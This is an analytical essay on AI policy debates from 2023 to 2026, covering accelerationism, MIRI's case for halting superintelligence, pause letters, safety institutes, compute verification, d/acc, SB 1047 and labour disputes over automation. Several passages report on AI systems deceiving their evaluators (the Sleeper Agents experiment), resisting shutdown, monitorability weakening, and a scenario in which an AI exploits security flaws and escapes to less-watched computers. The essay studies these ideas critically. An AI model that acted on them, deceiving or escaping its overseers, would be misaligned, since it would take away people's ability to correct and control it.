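The word "murder" is harder to defend. Murder requires an intention to kill, and if failing to speed up a cure were enough, almost everyone would be guilty. Andreessen's own firm would have to justify investing in cryptocurrency, which it promoted more heavily than most, according to the newsletter Disconnect. If people who delay AI are responsible for the patients it would have saved, then people who rush it are also responsible for anyone it kills. Later writers tried to estimate whether delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

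Andreessen doesn't weigh the harm of delay against the risk from AI itself because he thinks that risk is close to zero. He argues that AI is "math" and code, with no more goals than a toaster. But a chess program is also code, and it reliably works towards checkmate without being alive or wanting anything. Andreessen accepts that criminals and hostile governments will misuse AI. His remedy is to enforce existing laws and build defensive AI, with governments and companies working together. A government could also slow AI selectively, by delaying the training of larger general models while still letting a radiologist buy a cancer-scanning system this year.

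### Regulation as a route to capture

Andreessen's most influential argument concerns regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. He borrows an economists' story about US alcohol prohibition. Baptists campaigned for the ban because they thought drink was wicked, and bootleggers profited from it because it removed their legal competitors. In the dispute over AI, he says, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would gain if expensive rules kept out startups and free models. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, "even when the Baptists are right".

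Licensing can protect large AI companies from competition. If a licence to train a model costs ten million dollars in legal fees and testing, a giant company can easily afford it, but a startup may close. The giant company's executives can then publicly support the licence and present their support as responsible.

Andreessen's main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. Their size doesn't prove his point, because he doesn't show how large they would have become without the law. Dodd-Frank also aimed to make big banks' failures less likely and less dangerous, and he doesn't examine whether it succeeded.

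The danger of capture is a good reason to write rules carefully, for example by exempting small developers or setting requirements that apply only above a certain level of spending on training. But large companies may also lobby against rules, such as liability for harm or competition law, and profit from winning, so the danger of capture is a poor reason to have no rules. We still have to ask whether a rule would work, whoever benefits from it.

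Andreessen applies the test of motive unevenly. He suggests that many safety researchers are really bootleggers because universities and charities pay them. Yet TIME, citing The Information, reported that his firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, so he would profit from light regulation. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs made this objection in his marginal notes on Andreessen's essay. Jacobs also followed a link that Andreessen gave as an example of people paid to attack AI, and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits as well as some concerns. These objections don't refute the argument about capture, but they are a reason to judge investors and researchers by the same standard.

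### The institutions e/acc wants

Andreessen ends the June essay by proposing that big companies build AI as fast as they can, without government protection from competition. Startups should get neither protection nor help, and open-source models, which anyone may download and change, should face "no regulatory barriers". He also wants governments to help the West stay ahead of China, so his libertarianism has limits. Jacobs complains that he welcomes the state as a customer but not as a regulator.

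Many supporters of e/acc also think that powerful AI will be safest if many AI systems compete. They argue that customers will choose the systems that serve them well, which gives developers a reason to make them obedient and useful. No single system or owner will be able to dominate, and if one goes wrong, people can use the others to detect it and fight back. The argument resembles the case for dividing power between a president, a parliament and courts, and it is probably e/acc's best answer to people who fear a single runaway AI. Competition would also give some protection against a tyrant, which concentrating advanced AI in one government project would not.

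Competition rewards what buyers notice, though. If two delivery companies use AI to run their vans, customers will reward the cheaper service, but the children endangered by speeding vans have no part in that choice. Rival systems may also share the same flaw if their developers train them in similar ways. And some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. If one person uses AI to design and release a deadly virus, a hundred well-behaved systems can help make a vaccine but can't undo the release.

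Verdon's own theory makes this worse, because he expects competition to favour whatever is best at finding and capturing resources. In a market full of AIs, those that serve people might win, but only while people control the resources.

For government, Verdon is drawn to "network states", an idea from the investor Balaji Srinivasan. A network state begins as an online community, raises money, acquires land and then seeks recognition from existing governments. In the notes, Verdon imagines an "archipelago" of them with different rules, competing for members and capital until a few successful models emerge. This resembles Yarvin's competing company-states and relies just as heavily on people being able to leave. But a network state with no AI safety rules could expose everyone else to the systems it builds, and people living nearby would have no vote there and would gain nothing by moving.

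### Intelligence without humans

Verdon writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence need not stay in living bodies. He calls himself a post-humanist and contrasts this with transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings. He argues that consciousness will have to move into machines to spread to the stars, and that insisting on the human form will one day look as parochial as believing that the sun goes round the Earth. He adds that we would not exist if earlier species had been able to stop new ones from branching off.

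Sympathetic readers see this as a plan for survival, because the Earth will not last forever and minds that don't need air or food could live in far more places. Critics see indifference to human extinction. Ellen Huet of Bloomberg News called some of e/acc's ideas "deeply unsettling", particularly the view that AI might replace people as the dominant species. The notes support both readings, since Verdon says that he wants civilisation to flourish but never says that human beings must be part of it.

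Verdon wants the machines to be conscious. He says nobody needs to worry about intelligent "zombies", systems that think without experiencing anything, because evolution will put them at a disadvantage. He gives no evidence for this, and England's equation doesn't include consciousness. If Verdon is wrong, the future he hopes for could be full of activity that nobody experiences.

Andreessen, by contrast, borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but insists that the machine "works for us" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". He looks forward to a human population of 50 billion. A supporter could therefore put "e/acc" in a Twitter profile while believing either that machines will always serve humanity or that they may rightly succeed it. The two beliefs supported the same position on regulation in 2023 but had little else in common.

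### Who took it up

By the summer of 2023, Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, had both added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" brought the movement closer to the centre of the technology industry. It ends with a list of "patron saints", and the first two names are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two of e/acc's pseudonymous founders. The list also includes Nick Land and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist poet.

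Andreessen says that techno-optimism is "not a political philosophy" and that its followers are not utopians. Meyer (2023) disputes both claims in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The text supports Meyer at least on politics, because Andreessen takes positions on what governments and companies should do. He names "statism" and bureaucracy as enemies, and he includes "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the labels for what he describes as a long campaign against technology.

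The American government had also noticed the movement by then. In December 2023, at a defence conference in California, the commerce secretary Gina Raimondo warned against bringing a "move fast and break things" attitude to AI and mentioned effective acceleration by name. The same month, after Forbes had identified him, Verdon appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast under his own name.

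## 2023–2025: the safety case for slowing down

Andreessen puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity close to zero. Safety advocates who want to slow AI down think the chance is high enough to justify delaying even very useful systems. They argue that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to align or check it, that a failure could be irreversible, and that competition stops any one developer from waiting.

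MIRI's *The Problem* is the clearest short statement of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, made the same case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

### From capability to catastrophe

MIRI first claims that AI will not stop at human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can often enlarge a system just by connecting more chips. MIRI also expects AI to do more and more of the research that improves AI. AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go without studying human play, and after three days no human could match it. Go is a convenient example because its fixed rules and clear winner let a program practise against itself millions of times, but general-purpose models have since improved quickly at much less structured work.

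MIRI argues that alignment has lagged because developers grow these systems rather than design them. An engineer writes a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Nobody picks the resulting goals or can yet read them off the numbers. Evolution similarly selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes once led people to nourishing food, but now they lead to junk food. A model rewarded for pleasing its users might likewise end up pursuing something that coincided with pleasing them only during training.

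Testing may not reveal how a model would use real power, because a model is safe to test only while it has no real chance to take over. The problem is worse if the model knows it is being watched. MIRI cites Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which a model kept secret instructions hidden during evaluations. The researchers had planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment is evidence that safety training can fail to remove deception, but not that ordinary training produces it. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier AI agents were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

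An AI system has to get around obstacles to finish a long project. That ability would make a good system useful and a badly aligned one dangerous. People who try to switch the system off or change its goal are obstacles too, and money, computers and influence help with almost any project. The chess program Stockfish takes pieces because that helps it win, not out of hostility, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to push people aside in the same way. Engineers normally learn from failures, but people might not survive a failure of this kind.

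Competition makes it hard for AI companies to stop. Suppose two companies each believe that a year of extra safety work would halve the risk of disaster. If both wait, both are safer. If only one waits, its rival still releases a dangerous system and takes the customers, so each has a reason to continue even if both would prefer that everyone stopped. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 pause letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

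MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene aggressively. That estimate depends mostly on the step from "nobody can verify the goals" to "the goals will be lethal". MIRI says that most possible goals leave no room for people, so not knowing which one an AI will have doesn't make the odds of survival even. This argument would be decisive if training picked goals at random, but developers select heavily for helpful behaviour, and the result might be close enough to what they intended for people to survive. MIRI replies that evolution also selected heavily and still didn't produce the goals it selected for. That is a fair warning, but it is only one example, and nobody was supervising evolution.

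Other researchers MIRI quotes give lower or vaguer figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk at 10% within 20 years and, in 2024, at more than 50%. Jan Leike, who then helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said in 2023 that the risk was probably between 10% and 90%. The wide range suggests that nobody knows how to calculate the risk, but even the lowest figure would justify a great deal of caution.

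### How much each version asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called for a public, verifiable six-month pause covering every system more powerful than GPT-4. If labs did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that they followed them. Other AI research could continue.

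The demand for a six-month pause rests only on the premise that powerful systems carry serious risks which nobody is managing properly. Someone can accept that without expecting extinction. But the signatories also wanted the new rules to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and nobody knew how to show that about a frontier model in six months. They did not explain what should happen if the labs failed. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, but no leading developer paused in response, and campaigners were still calling for a slowdown in late 2026.

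Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME a week later, he proposed an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His position makes sense only if extinction is close to certain. A government that put the chance of extinction at 5% would also have to weigh the risk that the airstrike would start a war.

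In *The Problem*, MIRI calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it can be done without killing everyone. MIRI thinks that could take several generations of researchers. It also rejects the idea that a democracy should build superintelligence first, because it expects a superintelligence to kill its builders along with everyone else. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares limit the title's claim to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. They don't claim that safe superintelligence is impossible, so a breakthrough in alignment would remove their main reason for the ban.

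The Future of Life Institute moved closer to MIRI in 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 134,000 people have signed. The signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. The second condition would give the public a veto, even if every expert considered superintelligence safe.

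### Evaluation, licences and safety institutes

The pause letter's signatories also wanted governments and developers to quickly establish other safeguards, including regulators dedicated to AI, a system for tracking large stocks of computing power, a network of auditors, legal liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

Outside evaluation is the mildest of the institutional proposals. Independent testers might, for example, try to get a model to help design a biological weapon, or see whether it evades its operators' controls. Testing alone produces only information. Licensing would give the findings some force, because a developer would need official permission before training or releasing a model, and a regulator could refuse it after a bad result. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, published an open letter in favour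 of licensing. However, licensing is also the policy most exposed to Andreessen's objection about regulatory capture.

Several governments began by evaluating AI models without licensing them. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical bodies that test advanced models, work on standards and bring governments and companies together. Britain's institute had about £100 million to spend by 2030, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. None had the power to regulate, unlike the European Union's AI Office, which both tests models and regulates the EU's whole AI market.

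An institute without such powers can warn a developer about a dangerous ability but can't stop the release. It also needs the company's cooperation to test a model before release. Some critics cited by Araujo and colleagues worry that close relations with industry could affect the institutes' impartiality. Others think the institutes are too specialised and neglect fairness and bias, a complaint critical scholars would recognise.

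The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Under the treaty, countries would pause AI once the safety institutes judged that its risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable. This should appeal to people who think today's models are safe enough but would support a pause if a future model weren't.

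Such a treaty would also give a small technical body the power to halt a huge industry, so ministers and companies would have strong reasons to pressure its staff. The treaty would work only if its tests caught dangerous systems, and MIRI expects a dangerous system to pass them. MIRI also thinks waiting for evidence is probably fatal, because nobody can predict the point of no return.

### How inspectors would verify a halt

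MIRI uses the term "off switch" for a set of arrangements for shutting down frontier AI projects. Governments would identify the developers, track the hardware, and restrict advanced work to a limited number of secure, monitored sites. They would also decide in advance who could order a shutdown and how to carry it out. MIRI hopes people who oppose a ban will still support the off switch, since it would help in lesser emergencies, such as a flood of false information from bots during an epidemic.

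Inspectors would concentrate on chips because chips are hard to hide. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few factories and use a lot of electricity, while model files and ideas are easy to copy and send. In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published an example of an international agreement, a document of more than fifty pages that MIRI's *Summary* abridges. Under the agreement, countries would register large groups of chips, let inspectors monitor them, and ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit well below outside estimates of the amount used to train GPT-4.

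In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that monitoring might begin at more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $240,000 in mid-2025, so the rule would not affect someone with a gaming computer. At 40% of their top speed, those eight chips would need about ten years to perform 10^24 operations. A cluster slightly above the threshold is therefore no immediate threat, but a low threshold makes it harder to hide a big project by dividing it among many small sites.

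Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were, because the same chip can train a forbidden model or run software that reads hospital scans. Training also becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the computing power needed to reach the same ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train now would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years, which the cap would allow.

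For this reason the agreement would also restrict some research. Research would be much harder to monitor than a warehouse full of chips, and universities would have to accept that some computer science work had become illegal. The team thought its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but conceded that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will did not exist. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise admit that they are not policymakers and don't know international law well.

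### Whether anyone can test the claim

Andreessen says that arguments that AI could cause human extinction are speculation, not science. In the September 2026 revision of their study, Koçak and colleagues compare, premise by premise, what he and Yudkowsky each said on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, each extracted the premises from interview summaries and recorded whether the speaker had stated or only implied each one. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced a final one. Before looking for conflicting premises, the models checked whether one person could consistently hold both speakers' conclusions. If so, the pair did not count as a disagreement.

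Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagreed on four premises, two of which did not depend on the others. The first was whether the argument for existential risk has any testable content. Andreessen said it had none, while Yudkowsky described a specific sequence of events in which an AI system on a computer with internet access finds security flaws, escapes to computers that people watch less closely, and improves itself there. The second was whether the argument contradicts itself. Andreessen complained that the AI in the argument was clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough to follow a rule blindly. Their disagreements about how likely disaster is and what counts as science followed from these two.

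The idea of a superintelligence with a fixed and foolish goal is not contradictory, though a real one might not be like that. The chess engine Stockfish is extremely flexible in choosing its moves but never changes its goal of winning, so great ability can go with such a goal.

Andreessen is partly right about testing. Researchers can test whether a model finds security flaws, deceives its evaluators or resists a shutdown, but they can't safely test the last step, in which a system defeats humanity. If a safety advocate treats every reassuring result as a sign that the model is hiding something, no evidence can count against the theory. Negarestani found the same fault in Land. Advocates can avoid this by naming in advance the results that would change their minds. Andreessen's own forecast, that AI will save the world, is no easier to test, and governments have to act before anyone can test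 either claim.

Yudkowsky's conclusion in this chain is about what a misaligned AI could do, but none of the premises explains why an AI would be misaligned. Much of his case depends on that explanation, so settling the two roots would not settle the argument.

### What happens when a pause ends

A month before the pause letter, OpenAI had already published a reason to doubt it. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), the company argued that building advanced AI sooner might make the final stage more gradual, because there would be less unused computing power waiting for it. (The letter's signatories quote a different part of the same document, where OpenAI says that developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increase computing power. They reply: "That point is now.")

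Suppose the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year. If companies keep buying chips during a six-month pause, the first run afterwards could be twice as large as the last one before it. After a three-year pause, it could be 64 times as large. People would then face the change all at once instead of in several steps, without intermediate models to learn from.

The buildup of computing power during a pause is a serious problem if the pause is long and covers only training. It matters less for the six months the letter proposed. A halt that also limited chips and large data centres, as MIRI wants, would leave less computing power available when it ended. Companies that couldn't train larger models would also have less reason to buy chips, although they would still need many to run their existing models.

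The delay also has to achieve something. If researchers can make progress on alignment using existing models and theory, a delay may be worthwhile despite a jump in computing power. If they learn mainly by studying the newest models, a pause would also stop much of their work. MIRI thinks there is much to do first, while a company that believes in learning from each new release will think the pause wastes time.

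### Who would hold the off switch

An authority that could inspect every large data centre and decide who may train a model would be very powerful. If it let a few approved projects continue, they would face no competition. A government might also use the inspections to spy on foreign companies or harass its opponents. Verdon's warning about corruption at the top of a hierarchy applies fully to such an authority.

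MIRI replies that there would be no prize to monopolise, because whoever built a superintelligence would be unable to control it. The introduction to Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an interview with MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon, raises the other possibility, that someone could control it and would hold an unprecedented concentration of power. Supporters of a halt can use both arguments, since it is reckless to build a superintelligence that nobody can control, and everyone else would have reason to fear a person who could control one.

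The reply is weaker for ordinary AI, which people can control and use against one another. An agreement could bind armies and governments as well as companies, let rival countries inspect each other, and lapse unless legislatures renewed it. These safeguards would make the authority harder to abuse, but they would not protect people whose governments already use permitted AI for surveillance. An off switch for large training runs would also not prevent a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand decisions to AI one after another.

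### d/acc: speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (November 2023), partly in response to Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" and "differential". Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thinks AI is a special case, and that the market alone won't necessarily keep protective inventions ahead of dangerous ones.

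He wants a world in which defending yourself is easier than attacking someone else, and points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent. To protect against epidemics, he recommends cleaner indoor air, early detection of viruses and faster vaccines. For computers, he wants better encryption and software that programmers can prove is free of certain flaws. One of his examples for public debate is Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that shows readers' corrections to a post when people who usually disagree both find them helpful. Solar panels and satellite internet would let a town keep going if central systems failed. None of this needs a world authority, and much of it would be worth having even if AI never became dangerous.

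The main difficulty is telling defensive technology from offensive technology. An air filter is clearly defensive, but a program that finds security flaws helps a hospital repair its software and also helps a criminal break in. Satellite internet keeps a besieged town connected and can also guide drones. Even a purely defensive technology can encourage attack, because a country that no missile could reach would have less to fear from starting a war. The most capable AI models are the hardest to classify because the same general abilities are useful for both attack and defense.

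Funders can still ask who is likely to use a technology first and how quickly defenders could adopt it. A program that finds software flaws favours defence if hospitals install the fixes within a day, but may favour attack if they take six months. This makes d/acc useful for deciding what to fund but a poor basis for deciding what to forbid, because whether a technology favours attack or defence can change even if the technology itself doesn't.

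Buterin came to think that defence might not be enough. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he supported legal liability for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week, and any approval would have to cover all the chips. This is close to MIRI's off switch, but the bodies in charge could not use it to favour one company or country.

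### OpenAI's board and California's bill

OpenAI seemed to have its own institution for putting safety before speed, a non-profit board that controlled the company and had a duty to benefit humanity rather than investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no details. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them owned shares they expected to sell soon in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

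The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's dismissal was a battle between accelerationists and doomers, as people often describe it. According to OpenAI's summary, an outside law firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Emmett Shear, whom the board chose as temporary chief executive, had said in September that if AI was moving at a speed of ten, he would prefer one or two.

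OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not run the company without its staff or Microsoft. It also lost potential support by failing to explain its decision. Even if safety was not the main reason for removing him, the episode gives reason to doubt that a company's own board can impose an expensive pause, because the people who would lose money can threaten to take the researchers elsewhere.

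In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed legal safety duties on developers of large AI models. The final version applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and to some costly modifications of them. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, report serious incidents, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers for violations. The bill did not require developers to get a licence or pause development.

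Hinton supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Opponents feared that liability would stop companies from releasing open models, since a developer can't control how people use a model after they download it. The worry was reasonable, though the threshold exempted nearly every startup and university. Anthropic pressed for amendments to limit the state's power to sue before harm occurred, and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

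The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a good argument for also regulating particular uses, such as AI in hospitals, but a weaker one against the bill, because developers of the largest models often can't predict what those models will be able to do or who will use them. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

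## 2023–2026: labour critics and the control of automation

Labour critics care most about cases like that of a translator whose employer replaced her with a model that worked as intended. California's SB 1047, which was about mass casualties and ruinous cyberattacks, would not have helped her. These critics ask what companies use AI for and who decides, and they think both questions matter more than how fast the technology improves. A hospital, for example, could use the same model to train junior nurses or to do without them.

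Accelerationists often call such people Luddites, and some labour critics now accept the name.

### What the Luddites contested

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire they mostly attacked stocking frames, knitting machines that had existed for two centuries and that they operated themselves. They targeted employers who paid below the customary rate, hired people without apprenticeships or sold shoddy stockings, and often spared other employers' frames. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, wanted to keep out machines that would replace them. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812. Workers had few peaceful alternatives, because the law banned unions and fewer than one man in ten could vote.

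In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), the journalist Brian Merchant argues that the Luddites opposed how owners used machinery, not technology itself, and compares those owners with today's technology companies. His reading fits Nottinghamshire better than Yorkshire, where workers did object to the machines. But ownership was already a grievance a generation before the Luddites. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) quote cotton spinners who told Parliament in about 1780 that jennies, small machines that people could use at home, were "in the Hands of the Poor", while the factory machines belonged to the rich.

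### How automation can lower wages

Acemoglu and Johnson reject what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that higher productivity always raises wages eventually. An employer decides whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add to output. A robotic warehouse that needs only one guard has enormous output per worker, but a second guard would add almost nothing.

When machines take over people's tasks, demand for labour tends to fall. This can reverse if the machines cut costs so much that sales rise sharply and employers need more people for the remaining work, or if the technology creates new tasks for people. If the saving is small and there are no new tasks, workers lose their old work and get little in return.

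Suppose a firm prepares 1,000 tax returns a year and charges $100 for each, all of which pays for staff time. Software then takes over half the work. The firm passes on any saving, and each 1% cut in price brings in 2% more customers.

- **Small saving:** The software costs $45 per return, so the price falls to $95 and sales rise to 1,100. Staff receive $50 per return, or $55,000 in total, down from $100,000.
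- **Large saving:** The software costs $5, so the price falls to $55 and sales rise to 1,900. Staff receive $95,000.
- **Large saving and a new task:** The staff also start giving each customer $10 worth of pension advice, which customers think is worth the money. Sales stay at 1,900 and staff receive $114,000.

If the firm faced no competition, it could keep the price at $100 and take the whole saving as profit. Staff would receive only $50,000, however good the software was, unless they could bargain for a share. This is why Acemoglu and Johnson think workers need power as well as the right technology.

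Their main evidence comes from the cotton industry. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s but only 300 by about 1795. Cheap yarn created so much work for handloom weavers that many former spinners joined them. Factory owners then adopted power looms, and a handloom weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. Adjusted for prices, their pay also more than halved. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, far too few to absorb the 240,000 remaining handloom weavers.

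Rates for handloom weaving had already been falling for more than a decade by 1813, when Britain had only 2,400 power looms. Weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers probably pushed down pay before the machines did. The weavers' inability to bargain may explain more of the early fall than automation does.

### AI that makes expertise more valuable

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, apply this reasoning to AI. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They distinguish five kinds of technology: tools that help workers do their existing tasks, better versions of existing machines, automation, tools that let less expert people do experts' work, and technologies that create new tasks. In their view, only the last is clearly pro-worker, because each of the others can lower some workers' pay.

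Some labour critics imagine three AI systems for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay was $79,000 in 2024. One directs an untrained person through every repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, though it also helps novices compete with veterans. A third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, work that hardly anyone does yet. All three could use similar models, so technical progress alone would not determine which ones airlines bought.

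Acemoglu and colleagues think developers neglect the last kind because automation looks more profitable and because the field's highest goal is to build machines that exceed all human abilities. The economist Joshua Gans writes in *WTF is pro-worker AI?* that he still doesn't know what the term means after reading their paper. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so under their definition a tool that lets a nurse safely do a specialist's work may not count as pro-worker, even if patients get quicker and cheaper care. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that a technology can be good for society without being pro-worker. But a government then can't use the label alone to decide whether to support a tool, because the label covers only the tool's effect on certain workers.

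### The Hollywood writers' agreement

Screenwriters welcomed word processors but went on strike partly over AI. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that a word processor saves a writer time, whereas AI threatens to devalue the ability to write a story. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) ended its strike after 148 days (WGA deal summary, 2023), and 99% of voting members approved the new contract (Michigan Public, 2023). Article 72 of the contract has seven clauses on generative AI (WGA memorandum of agreement, 2023).

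| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| **A** | Generative AI means systems that learn patterns from data and produce content. Older tools, such as those for visual effects, don't count. |
| **B** | AI is not a person and so not a writer. Text it produces is not "literary material". |
| **C** | A company that gives a writer unpublished AI text to work from must disclose this. The text can't reduce the writer's pay or credit, or disqualify the writer from the further rights that go with original work. |
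| **D** | Writers need the company's consent to use AI and must follow its policies. |
| **E** | A company can't require writers to use AI that writes scripts. It can require other tools, such as plagiarism detectors. |
| **F** | Both sides keep their legal claims over matters the article doesn't settle, including the use of scripts to train AI. |
| **G** | Companies must meet the union at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss how they use AI and plan to use it. |

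Clause C accounts for most of the agreement's economic effect. Without it, a studio could generate a bad screenplay and pay someone the lower fee for a rewrite. Under the agreement, the studio must pay that person at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement for starting with no assigned material. The clause removes much of the saving from generating a screenplay without stopping anyone from developing better models.

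The writers won a say over how studios could use AI on them, and protection for their pay when studios did. The article does not forbid studios from generating scripts with AI, and it does not guarantee jobs. It also lets writers use AI if the company agrees. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the union's original demands included a ban on training AI with members' work. Clause F leaves that dispute unresolved.

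### Agreements since 2025

The writers' next contract, which runs until May 2030, keeps all these rules. A company must now also notify the WGA if it licenses scripts, or films and programmes based on them, to train a commercial generative AI system. The union says it can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. It did not gain the right to refuse a licence. Members approved the contract without a strike, with 90% voting in favour (Associated Press, 2026). Their main concern was the health fund, which was short of money partly because a shrinking industry employed fewer writers, and rules about AI do little for writers who are out of work.

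Actors face a different threat, because a studio can copy a particular performer or generate one who never existed. In 2026 people expected their union, SAG-AFTRA, to demand that producers pay into a fund whenever they used a wholly synthetic performer. The studios refused to consider this "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Under the compromise described in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, producers may not give a synthetic performer a role that a union member could play unless this adds "significant additional value". They must also notify the union and bargain first. If the talks fail, an arbitrator can award damages greater than a human actor's pay for the role.

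The contract does not define "significant additional value". SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, thinks the uncertainty will itself deter producers and expects each case to take about a month. That may deter a studio with a tight filming schedule, but an arbitrator who accepts weak reasons could make the rule almost worthless. Screen Daily reported that 91.4% of the members who voted approved the agreement.

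Video-game performers were on strike over AI for almost a year. Their 2025 agreement lets them suspend consent to new uses of their digital replicas during a strike, so that companies can't replace them with the replicas.

In February 2025, dockworkers at US East and Gulf Coast ports ratified a contract that bars fully automated equipment. The ban protects jobs more directly than the writers' agreement does, but it also rules out machines that might move goods more cheaply.

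### Employment among exposed workers

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a study that compared online job posts before and after ChatGPT appeared. Weekly posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for work that relied more on manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. These figures don't measure changes in freelancers' earnings.

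*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, even after allowing for changes affecting whole companies. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks, which supports the labour critics' view that the direction of the technology matters.

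*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, provides contrary evidence. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found almost no effect on either, and could rule out average changes of more than a percent or two.

Both studies could be right. Employers can stop hiring beginners without cutting the jobs or pay of existing staff, and this may barely change an average across all workers. Denmark also has stronger unions than the United States. Neither study covers 2026, when AI agents could complete much longer tasks, so the small Danish effects give little reassurance about current models.

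### More code, but fewer gains further along

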